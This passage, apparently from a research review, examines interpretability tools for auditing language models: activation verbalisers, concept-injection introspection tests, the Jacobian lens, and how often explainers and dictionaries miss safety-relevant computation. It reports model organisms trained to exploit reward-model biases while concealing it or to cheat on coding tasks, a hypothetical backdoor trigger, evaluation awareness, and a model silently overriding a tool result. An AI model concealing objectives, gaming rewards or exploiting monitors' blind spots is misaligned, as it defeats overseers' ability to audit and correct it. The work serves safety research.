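An explanation can identify its activation without helping anyone decide which of two statements about that activation is true. Denamganaï measured both abilities with the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, using the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader. The reconstructor turns each candidate account into a vector, and the test selects the account whose vector has the higher cosine similarity with the real activation.

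In the first comparison, the real explanation for each of 40 conversations was compared with explanations of eight other activations, and it won all 320 times. In the second, the real explanation was compared with copies in which another model had changed one claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright". It won only 60.2% of the time across 35 conversations. The standard error is 6.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

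The angles between the vectors show why the two results differ so much:

| Replacement for the real explanation | Average increase in the reconstruction's error |
|---|---|
| The same text with one false claim | 0.06 degrees |
| A light paraphrase with every claim kept | 1.78 degrees |
| The explanation of another activation | 23.86 degrees |

The reconstructor penalises a true account in new words more than a false account in nearly the same words.

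This is to be expected, because the loss compares one reconstruction with one activation and includes no competing account. To get close to the right activation, an explanation has to convey what distinguishes it from most others, and the topic and the last words convey much of that. Picking the right candidate out of nine takes only about 3.2 bits. "Trademark" and "copyright" occur in similar texts, so their activations probably differ little, and getting the word right barely reduces the error. Denamganaï conjectures that this holds for reconstruction training in general.

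The test favours the NLA because the reconstructor was trained with the verbaliser and its score uses the real activation, which a human reader never sees. But the test also assumes that the NLA's own explanation is true. Given how many claims are false, some comparisons were probably between two false claims, where neither should win. If only 28% of the original claims were true (the rate for named entities in the Opus NLA) and the other comparisons were split evenly, an overall rate of 60.2% would mean that the true claim won about 86% of the comparisons that included one. The 28% comes from a different NLA, so this calculation shows only that the result has more than one reading. On either reading, an auditor is badly off because the explanation may not contain a true claim.

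The result comes from one checkpoint, and all the claims are about the conversation itself. NLAs might do better or worse on claims about a model's plans. Denamganaï suggests adding a loss term that favors true accounts over false ones. That would address the cause directly, but it needs accounts already known to be true, which are hardest to get for claims about a model's internal state.

### Does the explainer only recover the text?

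A verbaliser might recover the surrounding text from the activation and then describe it as any reader would. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) call this text inversion in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. One reason to suspect it is that about 600,000 of an activation oracle's million training examples involve predicting nearby words. An oracle that did this would be using the activation, but an auditor would learn nothing that wasn't already in the transcript.

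In one test of the oracle, Qwen3 32B received word problems that were either complete or missing information. For example, one version of a problem gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its area. The oracle then received activations from neutral phrases that appeared in the model's reasoning on both versions, such as "That means we only need to". It gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never correctly identified the missing information. This result counts against the oracle only if the activations on these phrases encode whether the problem is complete, and they may not.

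In another test, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. This fell to about 5% of all answers when the team excluded those that a language model could get from the preceding text alone. The team also changed an earlier step in the reasoning while keeping the tested words the same. Every answer that changed to match the new step repeated a keyword from just before the tested words.

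One reply, from *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), is that some of the poor results reflect the oracles' tendency to answer "No". On one test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle was right only 50% of the time. But when each sycophantic case was paired with an honest one, the oracle's preference for "Yes" over "No" was stronger for the sycophantic case in 83% of pairs. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also compared pairs in their own sycophancy test and got only 60%.

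The stronger reply comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models, one to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". All three copies of a model read the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The NLA for the original model named a copy's own secret word at 12 to 25% of the positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the prompts were the same, the difference must come from the activations. The first section recommended this kind of check, which fixes the prompt and changes the activation. The result shows that NLAs can report information that isn't in the text, although a word that a model has been fine-tuned to hint at may be much easier to find than something the model represents only briefly.

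Still, a summary of the text seems to account for most of an NLA's reconstruction score. In Zhang and Turner's ordinary run, FVE was already 0.61 after the warm start, when the verbaliser had only learned to imitate summaries, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.70. Denamganaï describes an experiment by Anurin in which one model's reconstructor could use explanations from another model's verbaliser, with a loss equivalent to 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. This transfer would be surprising if the explanations mostly described something peculiar to one model.

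Researchers have tried to repair verbalisers in two opposite ways. Bauer and colleagues try to make text inversion less useful. They split a model's reasoning in two, give the verbaliser activations from the first part, and ask it about the second. Another model writes questions that are hard to answer from the first part's text. This method, combined with activations from five layers and a few other changes, raised the score on the team's own benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. But Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and say the verbalisers still hallucinate frequently.

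Repeated sampling helps with the hallucinations. On the secret-word task, one of their oracles was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised its accuracy to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases met that threshold.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, instead make text inversion the goal, using one model to reconstruct the source text from the activation. A separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best version scored 0.63 on questions about the gist of a text and 0.62 on details, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for an activation oracle. Readers can inspect the reconstructed text, which makes it easier to see where a mistake came from. But the method is trained only to recover the source text, so training doesn't reward it for reporting a state that the text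 doesn't reveal.

The reader can be a different model from the target for this kind of task. In the previous section, Qwen3-8B did poorly on whole activations from Llama 3.1 8B after training on SAE labels. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains an adapter that converts one model's activations into inputs for another. Using adapted activations from Llama, the smaller Qwen3-4B answered questions about the texts almost as well as Llama did, scoring 0.27 against 0.29 on a measure of word overlap. The adapter provided most of the facts about the particular text, while tuning the reader mainly improved how it answered.

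### What free text gains and loses against a dictionary

A verbaliser can in principle report things that a linear dictionary can't. Suppose a model's decision depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign. No single weighted sum of the coordinates shows this, but a verbaliser could compute it over its many layers. A verbaliser can also write "1987" where a dictionary has one unit for the 1980s and another for years ending in 7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs might have access to non-linear information, but their experiments don't establish that NLAs use it.

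However, nobody can trace a word in the description back to a part of the activation. With an SAE unit, one can calculate which entries of the activation made it fire, or remove its direction and see what changes. Each word a verbaliser writes depends on the whole activation, every layer of the verbaliser and the words before it. If an explanation describes the user as Russian, the activation may represent the user as Russian, or the verbaliser may have inferred it from a mention of vodka.

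Editing the explanation and reconstructing the activation from it partly links a word to a direction, as in the rabbit example. This shows how the reconstructor maps the word to a direction, but not why the verbaliser chose the word. The link can also be weak. In Denamganaï's tests, changing one token moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, while the original reconstruction was already about 22 degrees from the real activation.

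Omissions are as hard to interpret as inactive units. Torrielli and colleagues generated explanations at every position in four datasets of attacks and concealment. In three of them, only 1 to 30% of the explanations mentioned what an auditor would be looking for. In the fourth, 68 to 86% did, but mentioning the instructions to protect an access code was enough to count. A single explanation that doesn't mention a threat is therefore weak evidence that no threat exists.

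Reading every position takes a lot of compute because the verbaliser has to generate a paragraph for each. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, whereas an SAE could run on much more text. Torrielli and colleagues found that explaining 5% of the positions kept nearly all of the success rate on three of the datasets. They chose these positions with a model trained on transcripts where they already knew which explanations were relevant, so the reduction in compute may be smaller for an unfamiliar threat.

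Researchers can use dictionaries and NLAs to check each other. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced the computation with an attribution graph and found units for "ends in 91" already active on the original problem. This is good evidence for the NLA's account, but the check was possible only because the dictionary had units for a number's last digits.

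## What can a model report about its own states?

A model reports on itself without using an outside dictionary, so the dictionary's gaps don't limit its reports, but the reports are incomplete for other reasons. Models can sometimes name a concept that researchers have added to their activations, though they usually fail. In Claude models, such reports depend mostly on a small component of the activation that is linked to words the model could write. The models also use a lot of information that appears in this component only when a question calls for it.

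In principle, a model is well placed to report on its own states. When it answers a question about an earlier token, its later layers and attention heads read the activations directly, including any part that a dictionary would leave in its reconstruction error. But it is hard to tell whether an answer comes from those activations, because the model has trained on many descriptions of how people and AI systems think and could produce a plausible answer from that training and the prompt alone.

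### Injecting a known concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gets round this by putting a known state into the model. The method, concept injection, works like this:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and record the activation just before its reply.
2. Subtract the average activation for other words, which leaves a vector for the concept.
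3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations. Ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. From just before the question to the end of the answer, add the vector to the residual stream at one layer, multiplied by a chosen strength.

The prompt is the same with and without the injection, so a difference in the answers has to come from the activations. Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed a detection before mentioning the concept. This order matters because a model can also notice an injection by reading its own output. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then reported an injected thought.

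Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and it never claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection. The 20% is for the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, so it is close to the highest rate this setup can produce. The same injections didn't produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", which suggests that the vectors don't simply push the model towards answering "yes".

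In some of the failures, the injected concept affected the model's words but not its report. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Even in successful trials, the experiment verifies only that the model detected a concept and named it correctly. The model often added details, such as how intense the thought felt, which it may have made up.

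### Does the model detect the concept or only that something is odd?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, also detect injections fairly often and rarely report one when there is none. But both models also often reported an injection when there was none and the prompt instead told them that they were obsessed with some concept. When the researchers added "someone manipulated the text" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. A model that reports an injection may therefore have detected only that something is unusual.

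Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar gap in large open models. The models could detect that something had happened even when they couldn't reliably name the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

A general alarm can't explain Lindsey's successes, because it wouldn't let a model identify the concept as "dust". But detecting and naming still need separate scores, since an auditor would learn little from an alarm that doesn't identify the concept.

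Training also affects how well models do. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection is strongest when a model answers as the assistant character it acquires in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. None of the models that Lindsey tested without post-training had a detection rate higher than its false alarm rate. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to report injections, and gives an example where the model correctly named a concept it had never seen during this training. A low success rate is therefore not a fixed limit on what a model can report.

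Injected concepts are artificial, so it would be better to test states that arise by themselves. Singh and colleagues re-examined one such test, by Ji-An and colleagues. In this test, each sentence is labelled by how far its activation lies along a chosen direction in the model's activations. The model is shown some labelled sentences and has to label new ones. Llama 3.1 8B did well, but a simple classifier given only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well. The model may therefore have worked out the labels from the text.

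Singh and colleagues then used an arbitrary direction, found by training a probe on shuffled labels. Accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. Yet the activation still determined every label exactly, so someone with full access to it could have scored 100%. Either the model couldn't report this direction, or it had too few examples to identify it.

### The Jacobian lens

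Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find which activation directions a model can express in words. The method targets verbalisable information, which *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) defines as information that a model doesn't output but could if asked.

If we change one entry of the activation at layer ℓ and position t slightly, the final-layer activations at that position and at all later ones also change slightly. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. On a single prompt, it mixes the words that an activation generally makes more likely with whatever it happens to do in that context. The J-lens therefore uses an average:

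J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

The team averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. To read an activation h, they compute

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W_U is the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Sorting the scores gives a list of words. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in layer ℓ that belongs to one token, and these rows are the J-lens vectors. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ, which amounts to assuming that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one.

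For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranks high in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the activation's "spider" component with an "ant" component changes the answer from 8 to 6. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applied the lens to a similar prompt on the open model Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This reproduces the readout, but a readout doesn't show what a model's reports depend on.

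### The J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can between them span the whole space. As with an SAE, the decomposition only becomes informative with a limit on how many vectors it may use. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all points of the form

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a_i at least 0

where the v_i are J-lens vectors and k is usually at most 25. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such point, and the rest is the remainder. This is a dictionary too, but it comes from the model's own weights and vocabulary, so every unit already has a label.

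The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of activation variance. About 25 vectors are typically active at once, but many are near-synonyms. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the readouts at any one point, and only one or two in any single layer.

### Splitting a concept vector

The first section cited the central experiment as evidence that size is a poor guide to importance. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it in one word. Before the model answered, they replaced its choice with another item, for example soccer with rugby. They built the concept vectors much as Lindsey did and split each into a J-space component (k = 16) and a remainder.

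| What the team swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | New item among the top five outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | not applicable | 88% |
| J-space component | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

The team scaled all the swaps to the same size. A component with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, while the remainder has about 97% of it, so equal scaling enlarges the small component almost fourfold relative to the large one. The table alone therefore shows that the J-space component has more effect per unit of length, but not that it contributes more at its natural size. A second experiment helps address this, because when the team injected the two components as in Lindsey's test, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

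This may partly explain Lindsey's low success rate. If Lindsey's vectors split the same way, more than 90% of the variance in each lay outside the part that reports depend on. When Gurnee and colleagues instead injected the J-lens vector for a word, the model named the word in most trials. The two experiments used different models and setups, so this explanation is only a guess.

The remainder's small effect might still go through the J-space if later layers compute the concept from the remainder and write it there. To check, the team repeated the swap while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run. The remainder's effect fell to zero in the naming task and nearly to zero in the injection task.

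Part of this result may follow from how the lens is built. In the last layers, the J-lens vector for "rugby" is almost the same as the direction that makes the model output "rugby", so clamping it there would block the word regardless of what caused it.

A test with two-step questions is more convincing, because the clamped concept isn't the answer. The model has to infer an unnamed concept, such as China, and use it to reach the answer. The J-space component held about 10 to 15% of the variance in the vector for the unnamed concept. Across 90 prompts, swapping this component produced the answer that fits the new concept 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, but only 6% with the clamp. The remainder therefore affects reasoning, but mostly through the J-space.

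For reports, this brings back the inequality from the first section. Let z_J be the J-space content. If changing the rest of the activation while holding z_J fixed never changes the report, then

I(Y; report) ≤ I(Y; z_J)

So although the model has access to the whole activation, its report is as limited as if it had access only to a sparse code. This limit is approximate, since some measured effects are not exactly zero and the experiments cover only the naming of single concepts.

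### What the model does without the J-space

Much of what a model does seems not to depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-lens coordinates while Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence when the team inserted one. The results were similar across eight passages.

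In the Spanish example, the language's name was in the J-space during every task, but only some tasks used it. Sometimes the J-space doesn't contain the information a model uses, such as the character count that helps it decide where to break a line. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text of fixed width, the J-lens showed no numbers, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, the J-lens showed numbers, and the same swap changed the answer to 65.

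The team also suppressed the J-space more broadly. At each token, in a band of layers, they removed the activation's component along the ten most active J-lens vectors, sparing words that the model was about to output. The effect varied a lot between tasks:

- Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected.
- Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero in the strongest version.
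- Summarising, translating and writing sonnets fell well below the level of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.
- School maths problems suffered much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

The team removed ten vectors, but about 25 are typically active, so a task the model can still do might rely on the others. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates the removal by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely.

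### Outside the J-space but still reportable

These results suggest that much of what a model is using at any moment may be unavailable to its reports. But the line-width test shows that a question can bring information into the J-space, and a grammar test showed the same effect. When the model only had to continue a passage in the past tense, it did so correctly, but "past" never appeared in the readouts. If the team first asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. So the J-space at one moment is a poor guide to what a model could report if asked.

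The answer may also describe something other than the state the model was using before the question. A model that gives a line's length could be reporting the count it uses for line breaks, or it could be making a new estimate to answer the question. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, point to earlier work on arithmetic, where a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. They compare this with people, who often invent explanations for their own behaviour.

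Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, which inspired the study. According to this theory, the brain makes a small amount of information available for speech and reasoning, while specialised processes handle the rest separately. They see close parallels in the J-space, which is also selective and used by many parts of the network. They think the count of 25 active words overstates its capacity, because several words can describe one idea. Their main reservation about the J-space's structure is that, unlike in the brain, activity does not keep circulating within a single pass of the model.

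### How much of the remainder is really beyond words?

As *J-Space* notes, variance isn't a measure of information. The split also depends on several choices in the method. The 93% figure therefore shouldn't be read as the share of a concept that can't be put into words.

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has no vector for a multi-token word or phrase. On a story about blackmail, it showed only the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a vector for each of about 12,700 common words by averaging activations from passages where that word would come next. On two-step questions, this version found hidden concepts about equally well whether they were one token long or four, while the J-lens got much worse as the concepts got longer. The remainder therefore contains some concepts that the model can name.

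The remainder also shrinks as k rises, because the best approximation can only improve. A failed swap doesn't always mean that the information lies outside the J-space. Swaps worked on 42 of 48 trials with facts about countries and on none of 48 with relations between numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the lens's vectors for number words.

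Averaging can also hide a direction that affects the output. Suppose the third coordinate in the first section's example makes the word "yes" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely, by the same amount, in the other half. Its average effect on "yes" is zero, so the lens shows no effect, even though the coordinate changes the probability of "yes" in every context. A Jacobian also describes only small changes, so it can miss a coordinate that has no effect until it crosses a threshold.

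The lens's readouts from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing that can be put into words or whether the lens fails there.

An outside explainer may be able to describe information that the J-lens misses. In one conversation, a user wrote a despairing message in English, and Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. An NLA's explanations described the user as Russian before the message mentioned vodka, while the J-lens showed no Russia-related words at those points. The information may have been outside the J-space, or the NLA may have been wrong. We can't tell which from the Russian reply, because the model had read the word "vodka" by then.

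### A trigger that the model can't state

The hardest case for self-report would be information that a model uses but can't report in answer to any question. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on examples where it inserts a security flaw into code whenever the prompt contains a rare punctuation pattern. A probe trained on prompts with and without the pattern might detect it easily. If removing the probe's direction from the model's activations also stopped the flaws, that would be good evidence that the model uses this information. But the fine-tuning only trained the model to insert the flaw and didn't teach it to connect this direction with a description of the pattern. When asked what triggers the flaw, the model might only be able to guess.

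The closest evidence of information that a model has but can't report comes from grammar again. The team built a probe for past tense and removed its J-space component. Real past-tense sentences moved this probe by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. So other methods can detect information that the lens doesn't show in words. But the model can name the tense when asked, so it can report this information.

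There is also some evidence that trained-in behaviour does produce related words in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model organism trained to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the readout at the start of its response. However, the signal was already strong after the first stage of training, which used documents describing the cheating. The words may have come from those documents, in which case a trigger learned only from examples of behaviour might produce fewer of them. Words like "fraud" also wouldn't identify the trigger.

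The lens is poorly suited to settling this because it averages over about 128,000 tokens of ordinary text, which would probably not contain a rare trigger. If a direction affects the model's words only when the trigger is present, its average effect would be close to zero, even if the model could describe the trigger when asked.

A direct test would compare a model's behaviour with its reports. Researchers could train a model to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt, then use a probe to find the trigger's direction. They could add that direction to the activations on a prompt without the trigger, so that the model couldn't find the trigger by reading the text. If the flaws appear but the model's answers about what is affecting its code stay the same, however the question is worded, then the model is using something it doesn't report. The researchers could then train it to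 report other triggers and test this one again. If it now reports this one, the information was already available to it, and it had only lacked the training to report it.

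## Could safety-relevant computation regularly fall outside the vocabulary?

Explanations have missed safety-relevant computation in several tests, but none of these tests shows that they miss it more often than comparable harmless computation. In the clearest case, a dictionary trained on general text had units for some of a model's odd habits but none for the hidden objective behind them. However, dictionaries also lose information about harmless concepts, and this one may have lacked a unit for the objective because the concept is rare, not because it is dangerous.

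### What "regularly" would mean

Computation is safety-relevant if an auditor would want to know about it before approving a model. Examples are a plan to deceive a user and a suspicion that the conversation is a test. Let m_s be the share of such computation that explanations miss, and m_c the share they miss of comparable harmless computation. The claim is then

m_s > m_c

"Comparable" should mean that the two kinds have similar effects on the model's output and are about equally easy for a probe to read. The first comparison shouldn't also match them by frequency, because rarity is one of the main reasons to expect a difference, and matching would hide any difference it causes. If a difference turns up, a second comparison matched by frequency would show how much of it comes from rarity.

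Auditors can easily measure how often explanations miss harmless concepts. If m_s, the miss rate for safety-relevant concepts, is the same, they can use that measurement to estimate how often explanations will miss safety-relevant concepts too. If m_s is higher, auditors who rely on the measurement will overestimate how well they understand the model.

Testing whether explanations miss safety-relevant concepts more often than harmless ones would take many cases. If they miss 40% of safety-relevant concepts and 20% of harmless ones, then by the standard formula a study would need about 80 concepts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The audits below all concern a single hidden objective.

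### Where the information can get lost

An explanation can lose the same fact at four steps, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Step | How it loses the information | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a layer and token | The activation that the explainer reads doesn't contain it | Reading more layers and tokens |
| Decomposing the activation | The activation contains it, but the unit activities don't | A different dictionary |
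| Labelling the units | The unit activities contain it, but the labels don't convey it | Better labels, or reading units together |
| Writing the conclusion | The labels convey it, but the auditor's report leaves it out | A more thorough investigation |

With an NLA, the verbaliser does the decomposing and labelling in one go, so it is harder to tell those two losses apart.

Losses compound across the steps that produce a report. Suppose, using made-up percentages, that the choice of layer and token preserves 90% of the relevant facts, the decomposition preserves 60% of those, the labelling preserves 80% of what remains, and the writing preserves 90% of what is left. Only 39% of the relevant facts would then reach the report. Perfect labels would raise this to 49%, while a perfect decomposition would raise it to 65%. An auditor should therefore find out which step loses the most before trying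 to improve any of them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to choose which tokens to explain when they looked for evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is in a test. For each transcript, they generated NLA explanations at 50 random tokens of Claude Opus 4.6's responses. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 explanations directly referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion, and on seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. Among ordinary coding conversations, 2 of 50 met it, and both were about designing evaluations.

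But on one evaluation, which tests whether a model will resort to blackmail, the NLA found awareness less often than the model's responses stated it openly. The responses were several thousand tokens long, and the statement took up only a small part. If a suspicion shows up at 20 tokens out of 4,000, a random sample of 50 tokens includes at least one of them only about 22% of the time. Sampling can't fully explain the gap, though, because the NLA explanations for tokens right next to the statement didn't mention the suspicion either.

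### Reasons to expect more misses, and reasons not to

The simplest reason to expect more misses is that a dictionary is less likely to have a unit for a concept that is rare in its training data. Web text contains few descriptions of a language model deciding to mislead its grader, so a dictionary trained on it would need a huge number of units to have an even chance of including one for that decision. The study of the refusal direction found that such a dictionary can lack a clean unit even for refusal, which is common in chats.

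A model may also form a concept from many documents that each contain only part of it. Suppose 50 documents each mention one question from a company's safety test. The model might combine these questions into a concept of the whole test. That concept would appear in the dictionary's training activations only when the model recognises the test, which may almost never happen.

Safety-relevant information can also be small. For example, whether to comply with a request is a single bit and may account for very little of the variance in the activations.

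Computation matters for safety only if it affects what the model does, so later layers must be able to use it. This rules out many ways the information could be hard to find. But the information may still account for little of the variance in activations, and a hidden trigger might affect behaviour on only one input in a million.

Training is also likely to make models represent many dangerous concepts plainly, because people write a great deal about lying, crime and manipulation, and a model has to follow those topics to predict text. The same abundance of text gives a dictionary plenty of examples of these concepts.

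The reasons a dictionary misses some computation more often apply to harmless computation too. For example, the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked units for many London boroughs, which are rare but harmless. m_s would be higher than m_c only if safety-relevant computation were rare, pieced together or small more often than harmless computation. That seems plausible to me for a model's reasoning about its own training, and less so for harmful requests from users.

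### Hidden-objective audits

The best tests use a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Anthropic trained one to please reward models, which score another model's answers while that model is being trained. The model organism first learned from invented documents that reward models make 52 systematic errors, such as preferring recipes that include chocolate and marking down advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught it to exploit 47 of these errors and conceal that it was doing so.

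The model also exploited the remaining five errors, which it had not been trained to exploit. The only link between the 52 behaviours is that the model had learned that reward models score them highly, so Anthropic concluded that it had a general objective of getting high scores. An auditor who notices only that the model adds chocolate to recipes hasn't found that objective.

In the first audit, in 2025, four teams of people looked for the flaw. The three teams with access to the model and its training data found it, but the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. All three successful teams did so by finding the documents about reward models. One way they found these documents was to look for SAE units that were highly active on them, so a dictionary did help to find the cause. It may have contributed less than this suggests, because Marks, one of the researchers behind the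 audit, later wrote that semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, had proved a good alternative.

Anthropic then built AI agents to do the same job and described them in July 2025. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the audit 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. A single agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so it could miss the right conclusion even when its tools could support it. This loss happens at the writing step, so changing the dictionary cannot fix it.

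Bricken and colleagues, who built these agents, also tested them with different SAEs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first SAE may have worked mainly as an elaborate search engine for incriminating documents, and that SAEs may fail on any concept that seldom appears in their training data.

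A developer could respond by training the dictionary on all of the model's training data. That would include the relevant documents, but they might be a tiny share of the total, so the concept could still be too rare to get a unit. An outside auditor often wouldn't have that data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same flaw. This time they trained both an SAE and an NLA on general text only. They read activations just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a unit for reward-model bias. They also trained NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through.

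| Method | Layer | Names single habits | Names the concept behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE trained on general text | Just before the middle | Yes, such as chocolate in recipes | No |
| NLA trained on general text | Just before the middle | Yes | Yes, sometimes including the invented study |
| NLA trained on general text | Two-thirds of the way through | Yes | No |

The agents' results followed the same pattern. An agent counted as successful only if it established that the model knew its habits exploited reward models. With the NLA, agents sometimes managed this without access to the training data, while the SAE didn't reliably help in any setting. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's explanations and found the habit described as a known bias of reward models. Such descriptions were most common at the token that opens the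 assistant's turn. The NLA didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual habits, so it mainly helped them connect those habits.

The last two rows differ only in the layer. By the later layer, the model may have turned the general idea into a specific plan, such as adding chocolate, and may no longer be using the general idea. An auditor who didn't already know where to look could easily have chosen the later layer, since that is where the team usually trains its NLAs.

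The comparison in the table favours the NLA, so the table alone doesn't show that free text has a larger vocabulary than a dictionary. The NLA's verbaliser began as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights had already been trained on the invented documents, while the SAE was trained from scratch. This is a fair test of auditing tools, since an auditor can copy the model too, but it is less useful for finding out why the SAE failed. An NLA that started from a model without the flaw would be a better control.

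Agents that could search only the pretraining corpus, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could also search later training data. Agents with access to both seemed to assume that a flaw must come from later training, so they mostly searched there. Those with only the pretraining corpus often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once.

To judge whether safety-relevant computation would regularly fall outside the vocabulary, we need to know why the SAE had a unit for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. Frequency alone predicts this result, because recipes are common in general text and discussions of biased reward models are rare. A harmless invented concept taught through the same number of documents might also have been missing. The audit doesn't really test concepts pieced together from fragments either, because the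 documents describe reward-model biases explicitly.

### Probes for harmful intent

Researchers already know to look for harmful intent, so they can check directly whether a dictionary preserves it. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to detect from the activations of Gemma 2 9B whether a user wants something harmful. The correct label for a harmful request is "harmful" even if a jailbreak gets the model to comply.

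The task was deliberately hard. Some harmful requests came inside jailbreaks, and some harmless ones looked harmful, such as an instruction to count the words in a dangerous request without carrying it out. A separate test set used different datasets, jailbreaks and disguises. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

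| What the linear probe reads | Score on familiar kinds of prompts | Score on unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| The reconstruction from a Gemma Scope SAE | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| The reconstruction after further training on chats | 0.002 lower | 0.039 lower |

The whole activation represents harmful intent very clearly. The reconstruction keeps nearly all of this information for familiar prompts but loses some of it for unfamiliar ones. The drop of 0.048 means that the probe ranks about one pair in 20 wrongly, up from about one in 1,000. An auditor who tested the dictionary only on familiar prompts would have seen almost no loss, but a monitor needs to work on new jailbreaks.

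Classifiers that used only a few units did worse still. The best single unit couldn't fit the training prompts. About 20 units together could, but they also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. Training the dictionaries further on chats closed about half of the gap to the probe on the whole activation.

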